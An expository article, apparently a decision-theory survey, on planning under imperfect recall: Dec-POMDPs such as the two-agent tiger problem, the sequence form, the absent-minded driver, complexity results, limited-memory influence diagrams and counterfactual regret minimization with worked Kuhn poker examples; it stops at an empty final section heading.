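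Coming within a fixed distance of the best value is a more practical goal, but for one-shot teams it is hard too. Ran Raz's work in the 1990s on games for two players who cannot communicate implies that, if the members have enough actions, it is NP-hard to tell a team that can always succeed from one that can succeed at most 1 percent of the time. This is the strongest evidence that even large losses can be hard to avoid, although it concerns the worst case. In 2012, Vlassis and colleagues listed as an open question how hard it is to approximate the best value for agents that must randomize in the same way at every step.

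### Two agents and a tiger

The two-agent tiger problem is a standard small test for planning methods. A tiger is behind one of two doors and treasure is behind the other. At each step, each agent opens the left door, opens the right door or listens. When both listen, each hears the tiger on the correct side 85 percent of the time, and neither knows what the other heard. The team's reward is -2 when both listen, 20 when both open the treasure door, -50 when both open the tiger's door and -100 when they open different doors. If one agent opens a door while the other listens, the reward is 9 for the treasure and -101 for the tiger. After anyone opens a door, the tiger and the treasure are placed again at random.

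With three steps, the best plan is for both agents to listen twice. If an agent heard the tiger behind the same door both times, it then opens the other door. Otherwise it listens again. This plan is worth 5.19 on average. If the agents could hear each other's sounds, they could pool all four and average 13.02. Much of the difference comes from cases in which only one agent is ready to open the treasure door. This happens 37 percent of the time, and the team then gets 9 instead of 20.

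With four steps, each agent has 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 decision points and three actions, so it has 3^15 = 14,348,907 policies. The two agents together have 3^30, or about 2 × 10^14, joint policies, by the formula in *The Curious Case of Exploding DecPOMDPs* (Karabulut and Braun, 2026). A fifth step raises the number of joint policies to 3^62, or about 4 × 10^29.

Dynamic programming avoids listing every plan by building plans from the last step backward. A one-step plan is a single action, so there are three. A two-step plan is an action followed by a one-step plan for each of the two sounds, which makes 3 × 3² = 27. Continuing this way would give 3 × 27² = 2,187 three-step plans, but at each stage the algorithm discards any plan that is never better than the alternatives, whatever the state and whatever the partner does. If only ten of the 27 two-step plans survived, there would be 3 × 10²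 = 300 three-step plans instead of 2,187. But the algorithm has to test each plan against everything the partner might do, so it often keeps plans that the best pair will never use.

### The designer's approach

Another method turns the team's problem into a problem for one planner. *Designer's Approach* (2024), a chapter of online lecture notes, presents this idea, which Witsenhausen introduced for general control problems. One person designs the whole system before it starts running. The designer knows how the system works but will never see what the agents observe, so for each step the designer chooses a rule that tells each agent what to do for everything it might have seen or stored in memory.

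Given the rules chosen so far, the designer can calculate the probability of every combination of hidden state and agents' memories. This distribution works like a belief state, but no observation changes it, so the current distribution and the next rules determine the next distribution. The designer can find the best sequence of rules by backward induction over these distributions.

The disadvantage is that the designer has many options to consider at each step. At the fourth step of the tiger problem, each agent may have heard any of eight sequences of sounds, so it has 3^8 = 6,561 possible rules. The designer has to consider 6,561², or about 43 million, pairs of rules for each distribution that might arise. If the agents remember only the latest sound, each has 3² = 9 rules at every step, which makes 81 pairs. The number of policies then grows only exponentially with the horizon, but the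 agents may do worse because they forget earlier sounds.

Ashutosh Nayyar, Aditya Mahajan and Demosthenis Teneketzis generalized the idea in 2013 in what they called the common-information approach. An imaginary coordinator sees whatever all the agents know in common, updates on it, and gives each agent a rule for responding to its private information. If the agents in the tiger problem learn each other's sounds one step late, only each agent's latest sound is private at the fourth step, so the coordinator compares 81 pairs of rules instead of 43 million. The coordinator is in the designer's position when the agents have no information in common, and chooses actions directly, as in a POMDP, when they have all of it in common.

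This suggests a compromise for one agent whose selves must coordinate, though again only by analogy. The agent could update on whatever all the selves involved would know, and choose a rule for responding to the rest. In Demski and colleagues' example of a coin with an unknown bias, the agent can safely update on the demonstration tosses if the self that sees heads and the self that sees tails have both seen them. It can't safely do so if Omega considers every series of tosses, because the tosses are then private to each self.

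### Recent solvers

Researchers made progress on special cases in 2025 and 2026. Karabulut and Braun study large teams of interchangeable agents, where only the number of agents doing each thing matters. With two actions, two observations and two steps, each agent has eight policies, so a team of twelve has 8^12, or about 69 billion, joint policies. Counting only how many agents follow each policy reduces this to 50,388 possibilities. An earlier method counted actions and observations instead, which made the model smaller but increased the number of policies, because the plan had to respond to every possible count of observations. That method would give 13^14, or about 4 × 10^15, policies in this example.

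With their method, the work grows only polynomially with the number of agents, but the number of steps remains a problem. Twelve interchangeable agents with the tiger problem's actions and sounds would have about 10^77 combinations of four-step policies before any pruning.

*Risk-seeking conservative policy iteration with agent-state based policies for Dec-POMDPs* (2026) searches for good policies in which each agent has a fixed amount of memory and so has to discard details of its history. It does this because the exact dynamic program grows exponentially and does not scale to larger problems. The paper proves that its algorithm converges, which is a weaker guarantee than finding the best joint policy.

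*Scalable Solution Methods for Dec-POMDPs with Deterministic Dynamics* (2025) presents IDPP, a solver for large problems in which actions have predictable effects. IDPP adapts JESP, a method that improves one agent's policy at a time while holding the others fixed. Each improvement is a single-agent problem, which is much easier than the team's, but JESP can stop at an equilibrium that is not the best joint policy.

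## When the whole tree can be optimized cheaply

The hardness results for POMDPs and Dec-POMDPs assume that the input is a short description of the problem. If the input is instead the whole decision tree, with every history and payoff, an agent that remembers everything it has seen and done can find the best policy in time polynomial in the size of the tree. For an agent that forgets, finding the best policy is NP-hard even relative to the size of the tree.

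### Memory and randomization

Game theorists represent what a player knows by grouping the points where it acts into information sets. The player cannot tell apart the points in a set, so it must follow the same rule at all of them. It has perfect recall if all paths to any given information set take it through the same sequence of its own information sets and actions.

A pure strategy specifies one action at each information set. A player using a mixed strategy picks a pure strategy at random before play begins and follows it to the end. A player using a behavioral strategy randomizes separately at each information set. Harold Kuhn proved in 1953 that, for a player with perfect recall, every mixed strategy has a behavioral strategy that leads to every outcome with the same probability, whatever the other players do.

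A penalty kick shows how the conversion works. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a shooter who chooses left or right before the whistle and again just before kicking. The shot fails unless the two choices match. The goalkeeper jumps left or right without knowing either choice. For simplicity, let a goal be worth 1 to the shooter and anything else 0. One mixed strategy is to toss a coin beforehand, then choose left both times on heads and right both times on tails. The equivalent behavioral strategy is to choose left or right with equal probability before the whistle and then repeat that choice. In general, the player considers only the plans in the mixture that are consistent with its own moves so far, and takes each action with the probability that a plan drawn from that part of the mixture prescribes it.

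### The sequence form

A behavioral strategy can be described with few numbers, but the probability of reaching an outcome is a product of several of them, so the best strategy is awkward to compute. The sequence form avoids this problem by using the products as the unknowns. I. V. Romanovskii described it in 1962, and Daphne Koller, Nimrod Megiddo and Bernhard von Stengel developed it independently in the 1990s.

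A sequence is a list of the player's own choices along a path through the tree. The shooter has seven: the empty sequence, L, R, LL, LR, RL and RR. The realization weight x of a sequence is the product of the probabilities with which the shooter makes the choices in it. The empty sequence has weight 1. At each information set, the weights of the possible continuations must add up to the weight of the sequence that led there:

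x(L) + x(R) = 1

x(LL) + x(LR) = x(L)

x(RL) + x(RR) = x(R)

Any nonnegative weights that satisfy these equations describe a behavioral strategy. For example, the probability of kicking left after first choosing left is x(LL)/x(L). If x(L) is zero, the shooter never reaches that second choice, so any probability works.

The probability of an outcome is the weight of the shooter's sequence times the probability that chance and the opponent do their part. Against a fixed opponent, the expected payoff is therefore a weighted sum of the unknowns, with no products among them. If the goalkeeper jumps left, the shooter scores with probability x(RR), and if the goalkeeper jumps right, with probability x(LL). To find the highest payoff v that the shooter can guarantee, one maximizes v subject to the three equations above and

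v ≤ x(LL), v ≤ x(RR)

This is a linear program, which computers can solve in polynomial time. The solution is x(LL) = x(RR) = ½ and v = ½, which again means choosing a side at random and sticking to it.

An opponent with several information sets adds one unknown for each, standing for how well the opponent can do from there, and one inequality for each of its sequences. The program therefore grows with the tree and not with the number of strategies. A player who makes ten successive binary choices and remembers them all has 1,023 information sets and 2^1023 pure strategies, but only 2,047 sequences. (For very large games such as poker, programmers often use counterfactual regret minimization, which improves a strategy over many rounds.)

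An optimal solution can still contain bad moves at points reached only when an opponent makes a mistake, because the linear program maximizes only what the player can guarantee in advance. Miltersen and Sørensen, in *Computing sequential equilibria for two-player games*, credit Koller and Avi Pfeffer with this observation and modify the linear programs so that the resulting strategies are rational at such points too.

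### What forgetting breaks

Now suppose the shooter forgets the first choice before making the second. She chooses left with probability p the first time and q the second. She scores with probability pq if the goalkeeper jumps right and (1 − p)(1 − q) if he jumps left. The most she can guarantee is ¼, by setting p = q = ½. She could still guarantee ½ by tossing a coin beforehand to decide both choices, but she would have to remember how it landed. Tewolde and colleagues note that a mixed strategy gives a forgetful player a form of memory.

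The sequence form fails here because two different sequences, L and R, lead to the second information set, so the equations have no single weight to divide among the continuations. Averaging also fails because she can always choose left or always choose right, but she cannot mix those two plans evenly.

A lone agent that forgets only its own moves avoids this difficulty. In Demski and colleagues' button problem, the agent cannot remember which button it pressed first, but it can find the best policy by working backward as if it remembered. After pressing green, its best second press is green, for $10, and after pressing red, its best second press is red, for $5. The best first press is therefore green, and finding this policy takes three comparisons. An agent that remembers the plan can infer its first press without remembering the press itself. The same argument works whenever a lone agent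 remembers all its observations and forgets only its own actions, a condition game theorists call A-loss recall. The shooter satisfies this condition too, but she faces an opponent and needs to be unpredictable, so inferring her first choice from a fixed plan would not help her.

A player can forget for reasons other than a bad memory. Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, note that the forgetful player may be an organization whose members share its interests but cannot talk to each other. Tewolde and colleagues add copies of one program that run on many machines and do not know what the others know, and a driving assistant that is not allowed to store data about its driver. Designers of poker programs also make them forget unimportant details of past play, which leaves room for a more detailed description of the current situation.

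### The absent-minded driver

Piccione and Rubinstein's best-known example concerns a driver sitting in a bar, planning his trip home. The first highway exit leads to a disastrous area, worth 0, and the second leads home, worth 4. If he passes both, he spends the night at a motel, worth 1. The exits look alike, and when he reaches one he can't remember whether he has already passed another.

If he may not randomize, the best he can do is to keep driving, for a payoff of 1. Suppose instead that he continues with probability p at each exit. He gets home with probability p(1 − p) and reaches the motel with probability p², so the plan is worth

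4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p²

The expected payoff is highest at p = 2/3, where it equals 4/3. Randomizing helps because the same rule applies at both exits, and only a random rule can lead to different actions at each. Piccione and Rubinstein prove, following earlier work by J. R. Isbell, that a lone agent can gain by randomizing only if it may pass through the same information set twice.

The difficulty starts when the driver reaches an exit and thinks again. In 100 trips he would come to the first exit 100 times and the second about 67 times, so he believes with probability 0.6 that he is at the first. Suppose he now reconsiders p and assumes that the new value will apply at this exit and any later one. His expected payoff is

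0.6 × (4p − 3p²) + 0.4 × (4 − 3p) = 1.6 + 1.2p − 1.8p²

This is highest at p = 1/3, where it equals 1.8, compared with 1.6 under his original plan. He was certain to reach an exit, so he has learned nothing unexpected, yet he now wants to change his plan. If he always drove with p = 1/3, his trips would be worth 1 on average, less than the 4/3 from his original plan. He would want to change that rule too, because under it he is more likely to be at the first exit than under the original plan. Only p = 4/9 is optimal given the beliefs it produces, and it is worth about 1.19 on average.

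Piccione and Rubinstein saw a conflict between two reasonable principles. One is that an optimal plan needs no review unless information or preferences change. The other is that an agent should always maximize expected payoff given its current beliefs.

In *The Absent-Minded Driver*, Aumann, Hart and Perry deny that there is a paradox. They argue that the driver at an exit controls only what he does there and must take his behavior at the other exit as given. Suppose he expects to continue with probability 2/3 at the other exit. He then has a 0.6 chance of being at the first exit and a 0.4 chance of being at the second. If he continues now, he gets 2 on average at the first exit and 1 at the second, which averages 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 1 = 1.6. If he leaves now, he gets 0 at the first exit and 4 at the second, which averages 0.4 × 4 = 1.6. He therefore has no reason to abandon his plan. With any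 other planned probability, one of the two actions would be better. In a companion note, *The Forgetful Passenger*, they describe it as a general phenomenon that what is optimal when planning is also optimal when acting.

The driver who wants p = 1/3 is, in a sense, double-counting, because his beliefs give extra weight to trips that pass both exits and he also assumes that his choice settles what happens at both. Dropping either step removes the conflict. Aumann and colleagues drop the assumption that one choice settles both exits. If the driver keeps that assumption but counts each trip once, he learns nothing from reaching an exit, since every trip reaches one, and he again maximizes 4p − 3p². Piccione and Rubinstein themselves show that an optimal plan is stable if the driver's successive selves act independently. In *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox* (1997), their response to critics,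 they explain that they had meant to point out major problems with the usual model of imperfect recall.

Under a best plan, the driver has no reason at any exit to change his choice for that exit alone, but a plan can meet this condition without being the best. Tewolde and colleagues consider a longer highway with three indistinguishable exits, where only the third has a payoff, of 6. The best plan is to continue with probability 2/3, which is worth 6 × (2/3)² × (1/3) = 8/9. Suppose the driver has instead planned always to exit. When he reaches an exit, he knows it must be the first. If he continues this once, he will leave at the second and still get nothing, so he has no reason to change his plan, even though it always leaves him with nothing.

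### Small trees that are hard to optimize

In *The Complexity of Two-Person Zero-Sum Games in Extensive Form*, Koller and Megiddo (1992) gave an algorithm that finds the best guaranteed payoff in time polynomial in the size of the tree when the players have perfect recall. They also proved that it is NP-hard to decide whether a player who forgets can guarantee a given payoff. The problem is even harder when both players forget.

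Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues (2023) prove in *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* that finding the best policy can be hard for a lone player in a very shallow tree. Their game is the tree form of the puzzle in which a predictor checks an agent's answers in three situations against a randomly drawn clause. The player sets the clause's three variables one at a time. She knows which variable she is setting, but not which clause was drawn or what she has already answered. She gets 1 if her answers satisfy the clause and 0 otherwise, so finding her best policy also determines whether the whole formula can be satisfied.

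A formula with 300 variables and 1,200 clauses gives a tree with only 8,400 decision points, but the player has 2^300 pure strategies. If she could see the clause and remember her answers, she could satisfy it at once. The predictor's puzzle is hard even with every branch written out, because she forgets a chance move that she cannot reconstruct from her plan.

Settling for a slightly worse policy may not help. Tewolde and colleagues note in the 2024 paper that the problem stays NP-hard even if a fixed error smaller than 1/8 is allowed. In the clause game, if each clause has three different variables, answering at random already satisfies seven out of eight clauses on average. Unless P equals NP, no efficient method can reliably beat that by more than a tiny margin in the worst case.

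With absent-mindedness, the payoff becomes a polynomial in the player's probabilities, such as 4p − 3p². Tewolde and colleagues show that any polynomial can be turned into such a game, so finding the best policy is as hard as finding the highest point of an arbitrary polynomial. The problem is NP-hard even when the player has a single information set that she visits at most twice. The best probabilities may also be irrational, so it may be impossible to write them out exactly as decimals.

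### Policies that no updating self would change

An agent could settle for a policy that it would not want to change at any information set it reaches, given what it will do elsewhere. A lone agent always has such a policy, because its best policy meets this condition. The definition has two versions for absent-minded agents. A change of mind affects only the current visit to the information set in the causal version, but every visit in the evidential version. The versions are the same when the agent never passes through the same information set twice.

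Tewolde and colleagues prove that a policy satisfies the causal condition exactly when no small shift in the agent's probabilities raises the expected payoff to first order. An agent can look for such a policy by repeatedly adjusting its probabilities slightly in a direction that increases the payoff.

How long this takes depends on the precision required. The time is polynomial in the size of the tree and the inverse of the error, which is 1,000 if the agent accepts an error of one part in a thousand. If the agent wants fifty correct digits, the problem is complete for CLS, a class of search problems that always have a solution but have no known fast method in general. Problems in CLS are almost certainly easier than NP-hard ones, because none of them can be NP-hard unless NP equals co-NP, the class of problems whose "no" answers have short proofs. If the agent has perfect recall, linear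 programming gives high precision with little extra computation.

The evidential version is harder. If the number of actions at each information set is bounded, the agent can again find an approximate answer in polynomial time. For high precision the problem is PLS-complete, and PLS contains CLS and is probably larger. If the number of actions is unbounded, no efficient algorithm can reach even modest precision unless randomized algorithms can solve every problem in NP quickly. With several players, finding a causal solution is about as hard as finding an equilibrium in an ordinary game. An evidential solution may not exist, and deciding whether one does is harder than NP unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses.

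A policy that satisfies every updating self can be far from the best. In the button problem, pressing red on both tries satisfies both selves but earns $5 when $10 is available. It would still satisfy them if green on both tries paid a million dollars, so the loss has no limit. Evidential reasoning finds the best policy for the driver with three exits, as it always does when there is a single information set, but it can miss the best policy when there are two. In the 2023 paper, Tewolde and colleagues give a game in which a policy worth 1 satisfies both versions, while the best policy is worth 5/4. It is also NP-hard to decide whether any policy of this kind reaches a given value.

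Tewolde and colleagues ask whether the causal version is more suitable for agents with limited computing power because it is easier to satisfy. The result supports this only in part. The causal version is easier to satisfy because it is a weaker condition, so the policies that satisfy it can have lower payoffs. An agent that cares about payoff still has to search among those policies, which brings back the original difficulty.

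If the payoff is concave, meaning that no straight line between two points on its graph passes above the graph, then every point that satisfies the causal condition is optimal. The driver's payoff, 4p − 3p², is concave. *Certifying Concavity and Monotonicity in Games via Sum-of-Squares Hierarchies* (2025) develops a method for proving that a game's payoffs are concave and applies it to games with imperfect recall. The method uses the fact that a polynomial equal to a sum of squares is never negative, so writing the payoff's downward curvature in that form proves that the payoff never bends upward. Checking for concavity is hard in general, but an agent that obtained such a proof could rely on local improvement to find an optimal policy.

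### Diagrams with limited memory

A designer may also choose what an agent forgets. *Methods for evaluating Decision Problems with Limited Information* (Nilsson and Höhle, 2005) studies limited-memory influence diagrams, which Steffen Lauritzen and Nilsson introduced in 2001. In these diagrams, nodes stand for chance events, decisions and payoffs, and an arrow into a decision means that the decision-maker knows the earlier item's value when choosing. Unlike ordinary influence diagrams, they do not assume that the decision-maker remembers everything it learned earlier.

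Their example is a robot in a maze. It starts at random in one of 22 squares and gets a reward of 1 if it is at the goal after ten steps. Four noisy sensors detect walls to the north, south, east and west, giving 16 possible readings. At the tenth step, a robot that remembered every reading might have to respond to 16^10, or about a trillion, different histories. A robot that acts only on the current reading needs a table with just 16 entries per step, or 160 in total. Each entry can be any of five actions (moving in one of four directions or staying put), so there are still 5^160, or about 10^112, policies.

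The single policy updating algorithm starts with a robot that moves at random and improves the robot's rule for one step at a time, much as JESP improves one team member's policy at a time. Both algorithms can stop before reaching the best policy. Nilsson and Höhle test ways around this, including simulated annealing, which sometimes accepts a worse rule because this can lead to a better one later.

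For some diagrams, called soluble, the algorithm is certain to find the best policy. The agent starts with a decision that has a rule that is best whatever rules it uses elsewhere. It adopts that rule, treats the decision from then on as a chance event, and looks for another decision of the same kind. A diagram is soluble if the agent can settle every decision this way, and the combined policy is then optimal. A designer can check whether a diagram is soluble from its arrows, without knowing any probabilities or payoffs. Perfect recall guarantees solubility, because an agent that remembers everything can always settle its last decision first.

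The robot's diagram is not soluble. What its current reading implies about its location depends on how it has been moving, so its best last step depends on its earlier rules. If the robot could see its exact square, the diagram would be soluble even if the robot remembered nothing, because knowing the past would not help it predict the future. So perfect recall is sufficient for efficient optimization but not necessary. The same arrows also show which observations an agent can discard without loss, and discarding them makes the calculation faster.

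### Teams in a game tree

Two bridge partners share a goal but see different cards. They can be described as a single player who looks at one hand, bids, forgets that hand and then looks at the other. *Efficient representations for team and imperfect-recall equilibrium computation* (2026) treats team games and games with imperfect recall as equivalent in this way, under an assumption called timeability that excludes absent-minded players. The partners fit this description even if each remembers everything he has seen and done, a condition that *The Complexity of Pure Maxmin in Extensive-Form Games* calls multi-agent perfect recall.

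The hardness results therefore apply to teams, even with the whole tree written out. The complexity of Dec-POMDPs rises to NEXP because their descriptions are so much shorter than their trees. But the difficulty of a team's problem depends on how much each member knows that the others do not. If all members see the same outside events, the team is like an agent that forgets only its own moves, and it can find its best plan in polynomial time.

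Between these extremes, Brian Hu Zhang, Gabriele Farina and Tuomas Sandholm generalized the sequence form to teams in 2023. They assume that the members can agree on a random plan before play, as the shooter could by flipping a coin and remembering the result. As in the common-information approach to Dec-POMDPs, an imaginary coordinator gives each member a rule for responding to its private information. The coordinator also tracks which private situations are still possible, given its instructions and the members' moves so far.

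Suppose each of two partners holds one of three cards and must either bid or pass in public. The coordinator chooses among 2^3 = 8 possible instructions for each partner, such as "bid with the ace, otherwise pass". With 13 possible cards there are 2^13 = 8,192 instructions, and with 30 there are about a billion. Lengthening the auction adds points at which the coordinator must choose, but does not add instructions at each point. The work therefore grows exponentially with the number of values a partner's private information can take, but only polynomially with the size of the tree, so the method is practical when that number is small. In real bridge, a player may hold any of about 635 billion hands, so the coordinator cannot list the instructions for even one bid.

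## Whether local calculation can find the policy that is best in advance

A linear program sets every number in a strategy at once. An agent with little computing power would rather take its decision points one at a time, but then it can get stuck on a policy that no single change improves, as with the two red presses in the button problem. This can happen even to an agent that remembers everything. Suppose it can stop and collect $1 or continue, and after continuing it can go left for nothing or right for $5. Its policy is to stop, and to go left if it ever gets past the first choice. Changing only the first choice would reduce its payoff from $1 to nothing, and changing only the second would have no effect because the agent never gets there. Changing both would earn it $5.

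Counterfactual regret minimization, or CFR, avoids this problem by judging each choice as if the agent had set out to reach it. Right is then $5 better than left, so the agent corrects the second choice, and continuing becomes the better first choice. Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues introduced the algorithm in 2007, in *Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information*, and applied it to poker. They proved that in two-player zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss, separate calculations at each information set lead to an equilibrium if the players have perfect recall. An equilibrium is a pair of strategies that neither player can improve on alone. In these games, an equilibrium strategy also earns the highest payoff that a player can guarantee in advance.

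### Regret matching

A player's regret over a series of rounds is the utility it lost by not using the best single strategy in all of them. Its regret for one action is the total utility that action would have given over those rounds minus the total the player received. Regret matching, which Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell published in 2000, chooses each action with a probability proportional to its regret, counting negative regrets as zero. Regrets of 3, 1 and −2 give probabilities of 3/4, 1/4 and 0. If no regret is positive, the player chooses each action with equal probability.

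*An Introduction to Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (Neller and Lanctot, 2013) gives the example of rock-paper-scissors played for a dollar. A player who chooses rock against paper loses a dollar. Paper would have drawn and scissors would have won, so the regrets for rock, paper and scissors are 0, 1 and 2, and the player next chooses them with probabilities 0, 1/3 and 2/3. If the player then chooses scissors against rock, this adds regrets of 1, 2 and 0. The totals are 1, 3 and 2, and the probabilities become 1/6, 1/2 and 1/3.

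The average regret shrinks whatever the opponent does. Let R_a be the positive part of the regret for action a before a round, and let r_a be the payoff of a in that round minus the player's expected payoff. The player weights its actions in proportion to R_a, and differences from a weighted average cancel out under the same weights, so Σ_a R_a r_a = 0. Therefore

Σ_a (R_a + r_a)² = Σ_a R_a² + Σ_a r_a²

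If Δ is the gap between the highest and lowest payoffs and there are A actions, each round adds at most AΔ² to the sum of squares. Setting negative totals to zero can only lower this sum. After T rounds, no action's total regret exceeds Δ√(AT), so the average regret per round is at most Δ√A/√T. In rock-paper-scissors, this bound is about 0.035 dollars after 10,000 rounds.

An agent could treat each whole policy as one action and run this rule over all of them, but the list soon becomes too long. Leduc hold'em, a toy poker game with six cards, has only 288 information sets but more than 10^86 deterministic strategies, by the count in Bowling, Burch and colleagues (2017), *Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved*. CFR instead runs regret matching separately at each information set. (There are also indirect ways to work with the whole list. Farina (2024), in *Learning in extensive-form games*,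 notes that one can run a similar rule, multiplicative weights, over all the policies efficiently despite their exponential number.)

### Counterfactual value

For each information set I and action a, CFR computes a counterfactual value:

v(I, a) = Σ_h π₋(h) × u(h, a)

The sum runs over the histories h in I. The weight π₋(h) is the probability that chance and the other players take the actions that lead to h, and u(h, a) is the player's expected payoff if it takes a at h and everyone then follows their current strategies. The formula leaves out the player's own probability of playing toward I. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that this keeps the player learning about information sets it rarely visits. The regret for a in one round is v(I, a) minus the average value at I, weighted by the player's current action probabilities.

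Kuhn poker is small enough to show an update by hand. Each player puts one chip in the pot and receives one of three cards, numbered 1, 2 and 3. On each turn a player passes or bets one more chip. Passing after a bet gives up the pot. The player with the higher card gains 1 chip after two passes in a row and 2 chips after two bets in a row. The game has twelve information sets, six for each player.

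In the first round, both players pass or bet with equal probability at every decision. Suppose player 1 holds the 2 and moves first. If player 2 holds the 1, a bet is equally likely to win 1 or 2, for an average of 1.5. If player 2 holds the 3, a bet is equally likely to win 1 or lose 2, for an average of −0.5. Similar sums give the value of passing. Each of the two deals has probability 1/6.

| Player 1's move | Against the 1 | Against the 3 | Counterfactual value |
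|---|---|---|---|
| Bet | 1.5 | −0.5 | 1/6 |
| Pass | 0.75 | −1.25 | −1/12 |

The average of the two counterfactual values is 1/24, so the regret is 1/8 for betting and −1/8 for passing. Player 1 therefore always bets with the 2 in the second round.

The other information sets update at the same time, so player 2 now folds the 1 when facing a bet and calls (bets in reply) with the 3. Betting the 2 therefore wins 1 or loses 2. If player 1 passed instead, player 2 would now always bet, and player 1 would call and win or lose 2. Passing is better by 1/6 after weighting. The total regrets become 1/8 for betting and 1/24 for passing, a ratio of 3 to 1, so in the third round player 1 bets the 2 with probability 3/4. In equilibrium player 1 never opens with a bet on the 2, so the algorithm needs more rounds.

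In the second round, player 1 always bets first with the 2, so it never gets to the point where it has passed and player 2 has bet, but CFR still updates the strategy there.

### From local regrets to the whole policy

The central theorem is that a player's total regret is at most the sum, over its information sets, of the largest positive regret at each. To see why, take any fixed strategy σ* and compare it with the strategy the player used in a given round. Switch from one to the other a layer at a time, starting with the first decisions. Changing what the player does at I alters its payoff by the local gain at I, measured in counterfactual value, times the probability x*(I) that σ* plays toward I. Adding up the layers and the rounds gives

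total gain from σ* = Σ_I x*(I) × Σ_a σ*(I, a) × R(I, a)

where σ*(I, a) is the probability that σ* takes action a at I, and R(I, a) is the total regret for that action. Because σ* stays the same from round to round, x*(I) multiplies the whole total. It lies between 0 and 1, and an average of regrets cannot exceed the largest of them. Each term is therefore at most the largest positive regret at I, or zero if none is positive.

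The proof uses perfect recall when it multiplies everything at I by a single number. All the histories in I contain the same past choices by the player, so σ* makes those choices with the same probability for each history.

Together, the theorem and the bound for regret matching imply that the average regret after T rounds is at most Δ√A/√T times the number of the player's information sets. In Kuhn poker this guarantees an average regret of 0.01 chips after about 11.5 million rounds, although the bound is usually very loose. *Regret circuits and the Counterfactual Regret Minimization (CFR) paradigm* (Farina, 2021) shows that any local rules whose average regret tends to zero can be combined in this way, not only regret matching.

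### The average strategy

The guarantee applies to the average of the strategies over all the rounds. Suppose player 1 has earned U per round on average and neither player's average regret exceeds ε. Then no fixed strategy would have earned player 1 more than U + ε per round, so no strategy can earn more than that against player 2's average strategy. By the same reasoning, player 1's average strategy earns at least U − ε against any strategy of player 2. So if both play their average strategies, neither can gain more than 2ε by switching.

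The argument does not cover the strategy from the last round. In the Kuhn example, the probability of betting the 2 goes from 1/2 to 1 to 3/4, and an opponent who knew the latest probability could exploit it. Neller and Lanctot call this the most commonly misunderstood point about CFR.

The average must weight each round by the player's own probability of playing toward the information set. If the player played toward it with probability 0.9 in a round when it always called there, and 0.1 in a round when it always folded there, the average strategy calls 90 percent of the time. This is the same as averaging the realization weights of the sequence form.

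When programs update the players in turn, as many do, low regret alone doesn't guarantee strategies that are hard to exploit. *Revisiting CFR+ and Alternating Updates* (2018) cites a sequence of such updates that leaves both players with zero regret but highly exploitable strategies. The paper repairs the convergence proof by showing that each CFR update improves the strategy.

### Updating inside the algorithm

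Counterfactual value is closely related to ordinary updating. With perfect recall, the player's own contribution to reaching each history in I is the same, so it cancels when the player works out which history it is in. The probability of h given I is then π₋(h)/π₋(I), where π₋(I) is the sum of the weights. Therefore

v(I, a) = π₋(I) × E[u | I, a]

For player 1 holding the 2, the weight π₋(I) is 1/3, and the updated expected payoffs are 1/2 for betting and −1/4 for passing. The weight is the same for both actions, so it does not affect which is better. So as long as the other player's strategy is fixed, an agent that updates on its card ranks the actions in the same order as one that computes counterfactual values.

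The weights matter when the agent adds up results from many rounds. Suppose player 2 holds the 2 and faces a bet. In one round, player 1 bets with both the 1 and the 3, so calling breaks even on average and folding loses 1. In another round, player 1 bets only with the 3, and only one time in ten, so calling loses 2 and folding loses 1. Adding the updated payoffs without weights gives a tie. But a bet is twenty times as likely in the first round, so the weighted gain from calling there is 1/3, while the weighted loss in the other round is 1/60, and calling is clearly better. Someone who saw a bet without knowing which round it came from would get the same answer by Bayes's rule.

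CFR therefore finds the policy that is best in advance using only comparisons that an updating agent would accept. This supports the case for updating, with the large qualification that the algorithm makes these comparisons at every information set, including those for cards the agent doesn't hold. Player 1 can't decide how to play the 2 by thinking only about the 2, because the value of a bet depends on how often player 2 calls, which depends on how player 1 plays the 1 and the 3.

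The equivalence also requires the rest of the world to stay fixed while the agent compares its actions. Counterfactual mugging violates this condition because Omega's payment depends on what the agent would do when asked for $10. At that request, paying has a counterfactual value of −$5 and refusing has a value of zero, because the $100 lies on the branch where Omega doesn't make the request. Regret matching therefore learns to refuse.

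### Forgetting and teammates

With imperfect recall, CFR can settle on a bad policy. Suppose the agent in the button problem loses $100 if it presses red and then green, and the other payoffs stay the same. On the second try, it cannot remember which button it pressed first. Since CFR leaves out the agent's own probabilities, it gives both pasts full weight. Green is worth 10 − 100 = −90 and red is worth 5 + 0 = 5, so the agent learns to press red second, whatever it does first. It then learns to press red first as well, and earns $5 when pressing green twice would earn $10. (With the original payoffs the sums are 10 for green and 5 for red, and CFR finds the best policy.)

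In *No-Regret Learning in Extensive-Form Games with Imperfect Recall*, Lanctot, Gibson and colleagues (2012) construct a zero-sum game where the strategies stop changing after three rounds of learning but one player's average regret never falls. That player can continue from either of two information sets to a third, where it no longer knows which one it came from. Left is better after one and right is better after the other, so the regrets at the third set cancel and the player keeps choosing at random. Continuing then loses on average, so the player learns to pass at both of the first two sets. It would gain by continuing from only one of them and then choosing the action that is better after that one, but neither change helps on its own.

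They also prove that some forgetting is harmless. In a dice version of poker, players roll one die in each of two betting rounds, and the higher total wins. A player who remembers only the total loses nothing, because the rest of the game is the same after a 1 and a 5 as after a 4 and a 2. Forgetting the first roll removes 67 percent of the entries that CFR must store. The proof does not apply to the bidding game Bluff, but remembering only the last eight bids still saved 85 percent of the memory and raised regret only slightly after millions of rounds.

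Teams have a different problem, which is that local calculation can settle on a policy that isn't the best one. Suppose two teammates each press a green, red or blue button. The team earns 10 if both press green, loses 30 if only one does, and earns 5 otherwise. If both start by choosing at random, the expected payoff is (10 − 30 − 30)/3, or about −16.7, for green and about −6.7 for red or blue. Both stop pressing green after one round and earn 5 forever. Neither has any regret, because regret only considers what a player could have gained by changing their own strategy while the other player's stayed the same. Green is the better choice for one teammate only if the other presses it more than 7/15 of the time. Two opponents with perfect recall in a zero-sum game avoid this problem because all equilibria there have the same value.

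### Limit hold'em

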